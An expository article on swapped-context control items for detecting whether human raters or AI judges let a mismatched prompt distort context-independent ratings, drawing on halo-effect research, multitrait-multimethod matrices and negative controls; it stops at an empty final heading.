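# Swapped-context control items: testing whether raters judge the intended property

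## What a swapped-context control item is

A swapped-context control item tests whether raters keep their judgments of separate qualities apart. Raters are the people or AI models who judge the quality of texts, images or other material. To build one of these items, a researcher takes something that raters would judge anyway and changes only what surrounds it.

An answer to a question about how to make sloe gin might correctly tell the reader to prick the sloes, put them in a jar with gin and sugar, and wait. The same answer, word for word, is then placed under a newspaper article and a request to summarise the article. It is useless as a reply to that request, so raters who judged it relevant to the gin question should now judge it irrelevant. Their ratings of its spelling and internal consistency should not change, because the text is the same. If they now report more contradictions in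 the recipe, the change of context is probably the cause.

The recipe is the *target*, which the *rater* judges. The *context* is whatever appears with the target. Here it is a request and an article, and in other tasks it may be a reference answer, the surrounding text or a note about the source. The rater judges the target on *criteria*, which here are relevance, self-contradiction and spelling. Relevance is a context-dependent criterion because its correct rating depends on the request, while self-contradiction and spelling are context-independent criteria because their correct ratings are the same in any context. A swapped-context control item, or *swap item*, is an unchanged target shown in a context that is not its own and placed among ordinary items. A *leak* occurs when changing the context changes the rating of a context-independent criterion.

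Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, included items of this kind in an audit of chatbot ratings and called them "distractor" examples. Their tasks included requests for a sloe gin recipe and for summaries of news articles. Their written instructions told raters that correct but irrelevant information should pass on factuality and self-contradiction and fail on relevance, which is the rule a swapped-context item depends on. If raters given this rule still mark an item down on factuality or self-contradiction because it is irrelevant, a gap in the instructions can't explain the error.

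### Two predictions and four outcomes

Each swap item tests two predictions. The first, sensitivity, is that ratings of the context-dependent criterion will change, because the correct answer has changed. The second, invariance, is that ratings of the context-independent criteria will stay the same. Each prediction can hold or fail, so there are four possible outcomes.

If both hold, the raters noticed that the recipe was not a summary and did not let that affect their other judgments. This counts as a pass only for this kind of swap and these criteria.

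If sensitivity holds but invariance fails, the raters noticed the mismatch and marked the answer down for relevance, but also marked it down for something the mismatch could not have affected. A halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the ratings of separate qualities, would produce this pattern. So would a misunderstanding, if raters took "contradicts itself" to mean "does not fit the request".

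Results are most likely to mislead when invariance holds but sensitivity fails. A rater who ticks "no problem" throughout the form, or who reads the answers but skips the requests, will give steady ratings of self-contradiction that look like success. If the rater never took in the context, it could not have influenced the ratings, so their steadiness is no evidence against a leak.

When neither prediction holds, raters accept the gin recipe as a summary of the news and also report new contradictions in it. Random clicking can cause this, and so can confusing "yes" with "no". A form that displays the wrong request would give the same result, so it makes sense to check the item before blaming the raters.

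A single rating of an item can produce any of the four outcomes by accident, so it takes a pattern over many items to make the outcomes informative.

### How it differs from attention checks and gold items

Survey researchers and annotation teams already plant test items for other purposes. One kind is the attention check, a question with an obvious correct answer that respondents can give only if they have read the question. The most common form, according to *Characterizing low effort responding among young African adults recruited via Facebook advertising*, is an item that tells the respondent what to answer. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) gives another example, a question about the third word on the page, and notes that such questions look nothing like the real task, so a rater can pass them and still do the task badly.

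Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) describe such a rater in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* They hired eight people to label German TikTok comments for hostility towards immigrants, and mixed in checks that told the annotator which answers to select. They dropped one annotator who got only two of three checks right, below the required 80%. They also dropped one who passed the checks but whose average agreement with the others on whether a comment portrayed immigrants negatively was a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The checks gave no reason to think that this person wasn't reading, but they were judging something different from the others.

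A gold item is closer to the task because it looks like an ordinary item, but the organisers already know the answer. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) require that the answer be certain and that the item have the same format as the rest. They compared gold items with instructed ones (such as "Please select the first option") in an experiment with 90 annotators who chose between chatbot answers. For each type, they separated the annotators who got every test item right from those who missed at least one, and compared the two groups' accuracy on the remaining work. The gap was wider with gold items, so they better identified who was working well.

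A gold item for self-contradiction requires somebody to establish beforehand whether the answer contradicts itself. A swap item saves this expert labour because the correct rating of the recipe, whatever it is, is the same under both requests, so we only need to compare the rater's two ratings. However, a rater who overlooks every contradiction will be perfectly consistent across contexts, and only a gold item that contains a contradiction would expose them. A rater can also answer gold items correctly in their natural setting and still let the context affect their rating when it makes the answer look bad. A careful project can use both kinds of item because they detect different faults.

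The swap item does have a known answer on relevance, though, so one planted item can serve two purposes. A rater has to look at both the request and the answer to reliably tell that a gin recipe is not a summary of an article, so the relevance rating works as an attention check. The same rater also rates the answer for self-contradiction on the same form, and the leak test compares that rating with the one the same answer gets under its own request. Matching ratings are evidence against a leak only if the rater noticed the swap, so the researcher needs the attention result to interpret the leak test.

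Some projects use mismatched answers only to check that raters are paying attention. In the training phase for the Community Alignment dataset, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers in five countries, 9.4% of the tasks were attention tests of this type. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes one in which the request was for a school science essay and the responses were an essay, a text about a cruise booking, a recipe and a joke. The project removed annotators who failed two or more such tests. Because annotators chose the response they preferred and didn't rate separate qualities, the tests could not show whether a mismatch affected the rating of an unrelated quality. If the form had also asked about spelling, the recipe could have served as a swap item, provided that someone also rated it under a request for a recipe.

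The attention half of the test has become somewhat less reliable since AI agents began filling in online surveys. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, ran a set of detection tests on seven platforms. Depending on the platform, between 6% and 41% of respondents failed at least one of the five most effective tests, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. They also mention an agent, built by the researcher Sean Westwood in 2025, that passed an ordinary attention check. A pass therefore no longer shows that a person read the item, only that a person or an agent did. Swap items don't solve this problem, because a language model will also notice that a recipe is not a news summary. The leak half still works, but if an agent did the rating, the result describes the agent's ratings rather than a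 person's.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a team has 200 chatbot answers and collects two sets of yes-or-no ratings for each. Raters see the answer under its own prompt for one set and under another answer's prompt for the other. These two conditions are the *arms* of the comparison.

| Raters flag the answer as | Own context | Swapped context | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 6% (12 answers) | 95% (190 answers) | 89 points |
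| Self-contradictory | 3% (6 answers) | 11% (22 answers) | 8 points |

The sensitivity prediction holds. Raters rarely flagged answers as irrelevant before the swap and flagged nearly all of them after it, so they were reading. Ten swapped answers went unflagged, perhaps because the raters' attention lapsed or because the answers happened to fit their new prompts.

The invariance prediction fails. The leak is the share of answers with a self-contradiction flag in the swapped context minus the share in their own context:

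11% − 3% = 8 percentage points.

In both arms, raters judged the same 200 texts, so the number of real contradictions was the same, but they reported 16 more contradictions in the swapped arm. Checking whether this difference could be due to chance requires a confidence interval and a test that both account for the pairing of the ratings.

An 8-point leak is large relative to the starting rate, since the reported rate of self-contradiction more than triples. Still, of the 190 answers that raters called irrelevant in the swapped arm, at least 168 were not flagged for self-contradiction, so these raters kept the two questions apart most of the time. The leak is also a difference between two rates, not an error rate. Raters may have imagined contradictions in the swapped answers, or they may have read more suspiciously because an answer looked wrong and found real contradictions that they had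 missed before. In either case, the context changed a rating that it should not have affected.

### Who needs swap items

Publishing separate scores for separate qualities assumes that a fault in one quality doesn't affect the score for another. Suppose two chatbots contradict themselves equally often, but the first keeps to the request about as well as the 200 answers above did, while the second replies to something else entirely 30% of the time. The raters in the example would give the first a self-contradiction rate of 3% and the second a rate of 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 11% = 5.4%. Readers would conclude that the second is nearly twice as incoherent. The distortion would probably be smaller in practice, because ordinary off-topic answers are seldom as far off as a gin recipe under a news story, but the scores would still wrongly suggest that the second chatbot is less consistent.

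The same concern applies to an *AI judge*, a language model used as a rater. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes judges that either assess one criterion at a time or read the whole list at once and return a verdict on each. The study prioritizes judging one criterion at a time, following earlier advice on avoiding halo effects. This keeps one verdict from influencing the next, but the prompt can still influence all of them if the judge sees it every time.

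Developers who train models on separate scores have more at stake, because the model learns from any errors in the ratings. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 people rate chatbot answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They used the ratings to train a reward model, which scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores, with a separate output for each quality. While collecting the ratings, the team had to clarify whether coherence should take earlier turns of the conversation into account, and so whether it depends on context.

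A newer method, rubric-guided reinforcement learning, goes directly from ratings of individual criteria to a training reward. In the formulation of Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, the reward for an answer is a weighted sum,

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … ,

where each s is the score on one criterion and each w is the weight of that criterion. In the version that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, each score is a yes-or-no verdict from a language model, and training pushes the model towards whatever raises the total.

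When there is a leak, the weight on one criterion also affects the penalty for failing another. With the rates from the invented example, and a score of 1 for each criterion passed, an answer in the wrong context loses on average 0.89 times the weight of relevance. It also wrongly loses 0.08 times the weight of self-contradiction. This extra penalty is minor if the weights are equal. But a developer worried about contradictions might give self-contradiction ten times the weight of relevance, and the extra penalty would then be 0.8 against 0.89. Nearly half of the penalty for being off topic would come from the self-contradiction score, and part of the effort meant to make the model consistent would go into keeping it on topic. A team that uses only an overall verdict on each answer, and never looks at the separate scores, has much less reason to include swap items.

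## Why correlations between ratings cannot show a leak

A team that already has separate scores for irrelevance and self-contradiction can check whether they are correlated without planting new items, but a high correlation doesn't show that one judgment is affecting the other. Psychologists studied the halo effect through such correlations for decades. The two faults may really occur together, and the team can't tell whether they do from ratings that all come from one context.

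The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, while studying army officers' ratings of their men. One judge had rated 137 aviation cadets on several traits. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives the correlations, on a scale from −1 to +1 where 0 means no relation. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated at +.58 with those of leadership, +.51 with physique and +.64 with character. Ratings of general ability as an officer correlated on average at +.67 with ratings of flying ability, a much more specialised skill.

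Thorndike thought these figures were too high to be true. But Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, point out that he could compare them only with common sense. For example, a correlation of .63 between a teacher's intelligence and voice quality seemed unreasonable. It may have been, but nobody had measured how closely the two are actually related.

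### Two explanations for one number

Researchers on the halo effect call a real association between qualities *true halo* and an association that raters add *illusory halo*. A little algebra shows why ratings alone can't separate them. Suppose that a rater's scores for the relevance and the coherence of an answer are

x = a + g and y = b + g,

where a and b are the answer's real relevance and coherence, and g is the amount by which the rater's overall impression raises or lowers both scores. The covariance of the two scores, which is their correlation before rescaling, is then

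Cov(x, y) = Cov(a, b) + Cov(a, g) + Cov(b, g) + Var(g).

A researcher who has only the ratings knows the left-hand side and none of the four terms on the right. Two invented cases show how different terms can produce the same correlation. If the raters are perfect, so that g is always 0, and the real qualities correlate at .60, the scores correlate at .60. If the real qualities are unrelated, each with a variance of 0.4, and an impression unrelated to either of them adds 0.6 to the variance of each score, the scores also correlate at .60. Perfect raters are unlikely, but a real association between faults in chatbot answers is plausible, since a model that handles a long request badly may well make both errors in the same answer.

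Raters' own standards can also produce a correlation. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, imagine a football player and a drama student who each rate other men for likability and good looks. The football player likes hearty men and finds brawny men good-looking, while the drama student likes witty men and finds lean men good-looking. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men tend to be lean, each rater's likability scores will correlate with his looks scores, even though neither rater let one judgment influence the other.

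One proposed remedy was to also ask for an overall evaluation and statistically remove whatever the specific ratings share with it. *Difficulties in the statistical control of halo* argues that this inevitably removes real differences between people too, because those who are good at the separate parts of a job usually deserve a good overall evaluation.

A low correlation does not rule out a leak either. Several studies have reported "negative" halo, in which the ratings correlate less than the real qualities do. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* reanalysed two of them and found support for the explanation that inaccurate rating can hide a real halo effect. Suppose two qualities correlate at .80 and halo raises the correlation between the raters' impressions to .88. If only 70% of the variance in each rating is free of random error, the observed correlation falls to .88 ×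 .70 = .62, which is below the true .80 even though halo is present.

A leak can also leave a correlation unchanged. If every rater who sees an answer under the wrong prompt takes one point off its coherence score, the correlation between coherence and spelling among those ratings stays the same, because subtracting a constant from every score doesn't affect a correlation. The drop would show up only in a comparison of average scores between contexts.

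In the laboratory, researchers can set the true association between qualities. *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* used sets of videotapes that varied widely in how closely the performers' real qualities went together. The correlations in people's ratings followed these differences only weakly, and only extreme differences between the tapes changed them reliably. A rater's halo score also depends on who and what is being rated. Murphy and Anhalt (1992) found in a laboratory study, *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater, Ratees, or the Specific Behaviors Observed?*, that raters' halo scores were moderately stable as long as they judged the same people doing the same things. The average stability coefficient was only .20 when the behaviour changed, and .18 when both the people and their behaviour changed. A rater's halo score on one batch of answers would therefore be a poor guide to their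 score on the next.

By the early 1990s some researchers wanted to give up such measures altogether. Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, found that the field had no agreed definition of halo. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) called for a moratorium on using halo scores as outcomes in applied research, partly because nobody had separated true from illusory halo. *Beyond reliability*, a recent study of how people rate performances in simulations, notes that there is still no standard way to calculate the halo effect, and uses the spread of each rater's scores within a performance.

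### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske proposed a better standard of comparison than common sense. They asked researchers to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and to put all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. One of their examples uses data that G. D. Mayo published on 166 people. Peers rated each person's intelligence and effort, and objective measures covered the same two traits. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistently a method measures a trait. Campbell and Fiske had no reliabilities for the objective measures.

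| | Intelligence, peer rating | Effort, peer rating | Intelligence, objective | Effort, objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, peer rating | (.85) | | | |
| Effort, peer rating | .66 | (.84) | | |
| Intelligence, objective | .46 | .29 | | |
| Effort, objective | .46 | .40 | .10 | |

Two methods that measure the same trait should agree, which is called *convergent validity*. Here they agree to some extent, with correlations of .46 for intelligence and .40 for effort. *Discriminant validity* is evidence that a measure of one quality is not partly a measure of another. For this, the correlation between two methods' measures of the same trait should be higher than any correlation between different traits measured by different methods and, ideally, higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The traits should also correlate with each other in the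 same pattern whatever the method.

The peer ratings of intelligence do badly on these tests. They correlate at .46 with both objectively measured intelligence and objectively measured effort, so peers may have rated people as more intelligent because they worked hard. The peer ratings of intelligence and effort correlate with each other at .66, while the objective measures of the two traits correlate at .10. Campbell and Fiske call the halo effect considerable, but they note that .66 is still well below the reliabilities of .85 and .84, so the peers did distinguish between the traits to some degree. The gap between .66 and .10 is much better evidence than Thorndike had, because the .10 is a measured benchmark. This benchmark is imperfect, since an unreliable objective measure would also give a low correlation.

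Campbell and Fiske considered a score invalid to the extent that it reflects the method of measurement. The psychologist Samuel Messick later used the broader term *construct-irrelevant variance* for consistent differences in scores that come from something other than the quality being measured. A mathematics test has this fault if its difficult wording makes it partly a test of reading. A leak is another example, because the self-contradiction score varies with the prompt even though the number of contradictions doesn't. The term is useful here because it doesn't imply a particular cause, and a leak need not come from a halo effect.

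A researcher can use the matrix to study raters by treating each rater as a separate method, as Campbell and Fiske did with P.-L. Chi's large 1937 study of personality ratings. Ratings of the same trait by different raters should correlate more highly than ratings of different traits by the same rater, but in Chi's data they generally did not. This pattern suggests that each rater formed their own impression of each individual, which influenced all their ratings of that individual.

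The matrix is much less useful when raters share an impression. If everyone sees the gin recipe under the request for a news summary, they may all rate it as more contradictory than it is. Their ratings will then agree, and this agreement will appear in the matrix as convergent validity. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed significantly with each other and still showed halo effects and leniency. An objective measure would expose a shared error, but there is no objective test for self-contradiction in chatbot answers as there is for intelligence, and a second method usually means more raters looking at the same screen.

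Campbell and Fiske add that any test of this kind can show that a measure of one trait overlaps little with measures of the other traits in the matrix, but researchers can't generalise that result to traits outside it. Raters who distinguish self-contradiction from poor spelling, for example, may still confuse self-contradiction with irrelevance.

### The 2026 extension

In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) update the matrix in three ways. They ask several questions about each trait and estimate the trait from the answers with a statistical model, which corrects the correlations for random error. They then express each of Campbell and Fiske's comparisons as a difference with a standard error, so that researchers can test it. They also treat the two dimensions of the matrix as equals, because what one researcher regards as a nuisance may be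 what another wants to study.

The example uses data on 18,047 eighth-grade students in four countries, with five traits measured in each of five school subjects. Students' belief in their ability at mathematics correlated at .51 with their belief in their ability at physics, and at .35 with their extrinsic motivation in mathematics (the wish to do well for some outside benefit). The difference of .16 has a standard error of .015, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is weaker over the whole table, where the same trait in two subjects correlated at .43 on average, only .04 more than two different traits in the same subject.

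With raters, this approach would deal with the random error that can hide a halo effect. But it needs several questions for each criterion, and a form with one box to tick for self-contradiction doesn't provide them. The main difficulty would also remain, because even a precisely estimated correlation between two ratings may reflect a real association or an error that every rater makes.

### A comparison that reversed

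*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit of AI judges, shows how much a halo statistic can depend on the method used to calculate it. The audit examined, among other things, whether AI judges show more halo than trained people. Twelve language models scored 977 Portuguese essays on the five competencies of ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Most also scored essays from ASAP, a public English-language collection in which two trained people had rated every essay.

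Sunkavalli's halo measure is the average correlation between residuals on different competencies. A residual is the actual score minus the score that a statistical model predicts from the quality of the essay, the severity of the rater and the difficulty of the competency. When a rater's residuals for one essay are all positive or all negative, the rater has scored that essay higher or lower than predicted on every competency.

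Sunkavalli had registered the analysis before collecting any data. It compared the AI judges on the Portuguese essays with the human raters on two sets of English essays. The AI judges' average was .264 and the pooled human figure was .148, so the difference of .116 exceeded the registered threshold of .10. But the languages, essays and scoring guides all differed between the AI judges and the human raters. After an independent reviewer raised this problem, Sunkavalli had the AI judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted a single model to all the raters for each English set.

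| Comparison | AI judges | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| AI on Portuguese essays, people on English essays | .15 to .49 | .00 to .07 (set 7), .26 (set 8) |
| Same essays and traits, set 7 | .07 to .36 | .36 and .47 |
| Same essays and traits, set 8 | .27 to .58 | .53 and .59 |

In the second analysis, no AI judge showed more halo than the worse of the two human raters on either set, and most showed less than both. The human raters' halo figures (right-hand column) rose from .00–.26 to .36–.59, even though their scores were the same in both analyses.

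The likely reason is that a residual depends on the model's estimate of the essay's true quality. When only the two people's scores go into the model, any impression they share counts as quality and disappears from the residuals. When eleven AI judges are added, their scores largely determine the estimated quality. If a person then disagrees with them about an essay, all of that person's residuals for it move together and look like halo. Sunkavalli considers the question open until someone preregisters a comparison on the same essays, and doesn't treat the reversed result as the right one. The known result of the first analysis prompted the second, which might not have been run if the first had gone the other way.

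The same audit includes a large-scale example of a correlation that does not detect a constant shift. On the Portuguese essays, every AI judge's total scores had a correlation between .47 and .56 with the human scores, so the judges were nearly interchangeable by that statistic. But on a 1,000-point scale, the most lenient judge scored 30 points above the human average, and the most severe scored 189 points below it.

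Sunkavalli obtained a more informative result by changing the procedure. When the AI judges scored each competency in a separate call instead of scoring them all in one, the halo measure fell by half. The essays were the same either way, so a real association between their qualities can't explain the fall. The test was exploratory, but unlike the correlational comparisons, it changed one thing while keeping the targets the same.

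### One instructor, two films

Nisbett and Wilson distinguished a weak and a strong version of the halo effect. In the weak version, people use their general impression of someone to guess at qualities they know little about, or to interpret an ambiguous description. For example, a student who has seen only a photograph of a good-looking person may assume that the person is also kind. In the strong version, the impression changes people's judgment of something they can see or hear clearly. The strong version is the one that matters for a leak, because a rater with the whole answer on the screen has everything needed to judge whether it contradicts itself.

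They filmed two interviews, each about seven minutes long, with a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a fairly strong French accent. He answered the same questions warmly in one film and coldly in the other. In the warm film he welcomed class discussion, while in the cold one he allowed little of it and set weekly quizzes because he did not trust students to do the reading. Of 118 students at the University of Michigan, half saw each film. They rated how much they would like the teacher, and then how appealing or irritating they found his physical appearance, mannerisms and accent, all on eight-point scales.

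As intended, students who saw the warm film liked the man more, with an average rating of 5.48 compared with 3.18 for the cold film (t = 8.62, where t is the difference between the averages divided by its standard error). The films also affected the other three ratings. Most students who saw the warm film found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold film found it irritating. The results for his mannerisms were similar. Students who saw the warm film were about equally divided on his accent, while the great majority of those who saw the cold film found it irritating.

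This would prove nothing if the instructor had smiled more in the warm film, because his appearance really would have been more appealing. Nisbett and Wilson therefore showed the films without sound to 34 other students from the same course and asked them to rate his appearance and mannerisms. These students, who could not hear his answers, gave both films almost the same ratings.

| Rating | t with sound (118 students) | t without sound (34 students) |
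|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | 4.71 | below 1 |
| Mannerisms | 4.06 | below 1 |
| Accent | 3.78 | not testable |

The silent films make the experiment evidence of a halo effect, because they show that the target stayed much the same while the students' opinion of the man changed. But a silent film can't show whether the instructor's accent was harsher in the cold version, so the result for accent rests on the assumption that it wasn't. Also, only 34 people saw the silent films. If half of them saw each one, a difference in appearance as large as the one with sound would have given a t of about 2.5 on average, so the check makes a difference of that size unlikely, but it could easily have missed a real difference half as large. With text, a researcher can avoid both problems by copying the target exactly, but anyone who records a target twice needs the equivalent of the silent film.

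Most of the students did not recognize the effect when asked about it. Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of the original 118 whether their liking for the teacher had influenced their other ratings, and most said it had not. They asked another 56 whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold film tended to say that all three had made them like him less, roughly the opposite of what had happened. In interviews afterwards, most students continued to deny the effect, some of them heatedly. A team therefore can't find out whether a prompt has influenced its raters by asking them, even if they answer honestly.

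### A photograph attached to an essay

In 1974, David Landy and Harold Sigall ran an experiment that was even closer to a swap item. Male college students judged an essay with a photograph of the woman who had supposedly written it. According to Nisbett and Wilson's account, they rated the essay substantially higher if the woman was attractive, especially when the essay was relatively poor. The text was the same under either photograph, so no silent film was needed, and the students could judge its quality by reading it.

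Nisbett and Wilson didn't count this as strictly a study of the halo effect, because the photograph changed a single attribute of the writer rather than the students' overall evaluation of her, and because the students rated her essay rather than another of her attributes. But the rating changed with the photograph, which is part of the context, and the quality of an essay doesn't depend on its author's looks. That is still a leak, whether or not the photograph changed the rating by changing the students' general opinion of the writer.

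A later experiment on teachers is harder to interpret. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, students who were told that a lecturer was warm rated him as a more effective teacher, more sociable, more humorous and less irritable than students who were told he was cold. The lecturer's stated field, physical education or social psychology, made no difference. The direction of the effect agrees with Nisbett and Wilson's result, but being told that someone is warm is a fairly good reason to expect him to be sociable. For such traits the students may have been making a sensible inference, which would be at most the weak version of the effect. The experiment therefore supports the general idea but does not replicate the finding about appearance.

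A team can use the method of the two 1970s experiments with paid raters of chatbot answers, but it can't assume the numbers will be the same. The students were judging people they might like or dislike, or the work of such people, and a misplaced recipe may provoke much less feeling.

### Measuring an effect that should be zero

Epidemiologists use a similar method, called a *negative control*, to find hidden bias. Marc Lipsitch and colleagues set out the logic in 2010. Studies had found that older people who got a flu vaccination were much less likely to die during the winter. The vaccine might have saved them, but healthier people might also have been more likely to get vaccinated. To separate these explanations, researchers can compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups before the flu season, when there is hardly any flu to prevent. They can also compare how often each group goes to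 hospital with injuries, which a flu vaccine doesn't prevent. If the vaccinated group still does better, the groups must differ in some other way, which probably explains at least part of the apparent winter benefit.

A negative control needs an outcome that the suspected bias can affect but the treatment cannot. Injuries are useful because frail people fall more often, so a difference in general health between the groups would make their injury rates differ. An outcome that neither the vaccine nor poor health could affect would show no difference, however biased the study.

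Sunkavalli used negative controls in the essay audit for a different purpose, to check whether the AI judges had memorised the essays, which were public and might have been in their training data. Each judge received the opening of an essay and had to continue it. Sunkavalli then compared how much the continuations overlapped with the original text for the students' essays and for synthetic essays made as controls. If a judge had reproduced the students' essays much more closely than the synthetic ones, memorisation would have been a likely explanation. None of the 22 pairings of a judge with an essay collection reached the threshold for suspicion.

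In a swap item, the rating of self-contradiction is the negative control, and it meets the first condition because the text is unchanged. In the vaccine studies, people chose whether to be vaccinated, so the researchers had to work out how the groups differed. If a team instead randomly assigns the context each rater sees, any difference in ratings beyond chance must come from the change of context. The team doesn't need to estimate how closely relevance and self-contradiction are correlated in real answers, because raters in both arms see the same answers.

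The second condition still applies. Raters who dislike an irrelevant answer may read it less charitably and see contradictions in it, but they are less likely to see spelling mistakes that aren't there. If spelling were the only rating expected to stay fixed, a difference of zero might mean only that a bad impression hardly affects spelling ratings.

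## Deciding which judgments should stay fixed

A rating can serve as a negative control only if swapping the context doesn't change its correct value. Spelling ratings clearly meet this condition, but harmfulness and politeness ratings often don't. A team that expects those ratings to stay fixed may count its raters' good judgment as a leak. Before collecting data, the designer should therefore write down, for each criterion, whether the correct rating may change with the context, and why.

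A team has to state which judgments should stay fixed before it sees the ratings, because it can explain almost any result afterwards. If ratings of harm rise after the swap, the team can say that harm depends on the situation, and if they don't, it can say that the words were the same. Both explanations are reasonable, so neither result would count against the raters.

### Frames of reference

The classification in *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods* (Belz, Mille and Howcroft, 2020) helps in deciding which judgments should stay fixed. Belz and colleagues wanted to establish when two evaluations of computer-generated text measure the same thing. One property they record for each criterion is its frame of reference, meaning whatever a rater has to consult besides the text.

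Some criteria concern the quality of the output alone. A rater can judge poeticness, for example, by reading only the poem. Other criteria concern quality relative to the input. If a system writes quiz questions about a passage, "answerability" is the degree to which the passage contains the answer, so the rater has to read the passage too. A criterion can also be relative to an outside standard, as factual accuracy is relative to a source of knowledge about the world.

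When a swap replaces the prompt, the correct rating of poeticness stays the same because the poem is unchanged, but the correct rating of answerability may change because the passage was part of the prompt. The correct rating of factual accuracy depends on what raters check the answer against. It stays the same if they use the facts of the world, but may change if they use a document attached to the prompt, because the swap replaces that document too. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025), a catalogue of 111 criteria, lists these two kinds of accuracy separately, as "factual truth" and "relative factual accuracy". It also adds a fourth frame of reference, the target output, for comparisons with a model answer. A rating of similarity to a model answer should change when the swap replaces that answer, but not when it replaces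 only the prompt.

The designer therefore has to write down what each criterion is relative to and what the swap will replace. A convenient place to record the first is *The Human Evaluation Datasheet*, a standard form for the details of human evaluation experiments. In version 1.0 (2021), the designer chooses one of the three original frames of reference for every criterion. Some newer evaluation projects include the distinction from the start. For example, *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a test suite for Russian-speaking language models, has three levels of criteria and calls the first "context-independent assessment".

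A criterion's name is a poor guide to its frame of reference. Among the evaluations of "coherence" that Belz and colleagues collected in 2020, one measured whether a question was coherent with the previous ones, and another measured whether a sentence had any meaning. Replacing the context could change the correct rating in the first evaluation but not in the second. Readers often can't check which kind of evaluation a paper used, because papers omitted the question that raters saw for about two-thirds of the 468 evaluations in a related survey.

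When the name, the definition and the question disagree, the 2025 taxonomy follows the question, because that is what raters answer. Its worked example is a 2018 evaluation of "naturalness" by Jekaterina Novikova and colleagues, who asked, "Could the utterance have been produced by a native speaker?" A rater can answer this from the sentence alone, so the correct answer stays fixed when the context changes. Naturalness in the usual sense depends on the situation. "Is your bank account overdrawn" is good English but odd in the middle of cooking instructions. Novikova's raters also saw the input data and a second system's output on the same screen, and Belz and colleagues remark in a footnote that these may have affected the ratings even though the question didn't mention them. Such an effect would be a leak that a swap item could detect.

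### Predictions for an invented assistant

A hypothetical chain of hardware stores has an assistant that answers customers' questions. The team plans to show each answer under a different customer's question and has written down these predictions.

| Criterion | Correct rating after the swap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Same | The rater needs only the answer, unless a customer asked for American or British spelling |
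| Self-contradiction | Same, if the answer stands alone | Two statements conflict under any question, provided it is clear what they refer to |
| Factual accuracy | Same, if the answer stands alone | The facts don't change, but the question may determine what the answer claims |
| Politeness | May change | An insult is rude anywhere, but cheerfulness is rude in reply to bad news |
| Harmfulness | May change | Advice that is safe for one product may be dangerous for another |
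| Refusal | May change | Refusing is an error only if the request was reasonable |
| Format | May change | Only a request can make a format wrong |
| Relevance | Changes | The answer was written for another question, though a few answers will fit both |

"May change" is an honest entry, but no result could contradict it, so the team can't learn anything about its raters from those four rows until it makes more definite predictions.

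### Answers that depend on the question for their meaning

"It opens at nine" is neither true nor false until the context establishes what "it" refers to. If the store in Leeds opens at nine and its café at ten, the sentence is true in reply to a question about the store and false in reply to one about the café. A rater who calls it accurate in the first context and inaccurate in the second is right both times. If the question is about returning a drill, "it" may refer to nothing that opens, in which case the sentence has no correct accuracy rating.

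Missing details can cause the same problem as pronouns. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026), which presents a method for checking facts in generated text, discusses the statement that France has a population of 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. Fact-checking systems often split such a statement into short claims, and "France has a population of 64.5 million" omits the year and the exclusion of overseas departments. The short claim would be false as a reply to a question about 1990.

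Whether a reply contradicts itself can also depend on the question, for the same reason. "It opens at nine. It opens at ten" is a contradiction if the customer asked about the store, but a clumsy, consistent answer if they asked about the store and the café. A full recipe for sloe gin avoids this problem because it names everything it talks about, but a customer-service assistant gives many short replies that can leave their subject unnamed.

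Careful instructions solve only part of this problem. Hosking and colleagues asked their raters whether a response was factually incorrect "regardless of what the request said", because a rater might otherwise accept a false statement that the prompt supported. This instruction keeps raters from using the prompt as the standard of truth, but they still need the prompt to work out what a word like "it" refers to in the response.

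### Refusals and formats

Whether a refusal is correct depends on the request. An assistant should refuse to give out another customer's home address, but not the opening hours. The refusal question in the same audit accounts for this by beginning "If the request is reasonable". Hosking and colleagues nevertheless regard an unchanged refusal rate as the correct result for their swapped items. Their choice is defensible, because the requests were for how-to guides, product descriptions and news summaries. If nearly all of these were reasonable, a refusal that was an error under one request would also have been an error under another. If the hardware chain's customers sometimes ask for things that the assistant should refuse, its team can make the same prediction only by restricting the swaps to reasonable requests.

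Format works similarly. Three numbered steps are right for a customer who asked for numbered steps but wrong for one who asked for a single sentence. If the new customer didn't specify a format, any format is acceptable, even one that broke the original customer's instructions. A swap can therefore correctly raise or lower the rate of format errors, and the increases and decreases may cancel out in the average.

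### Harm and politeness

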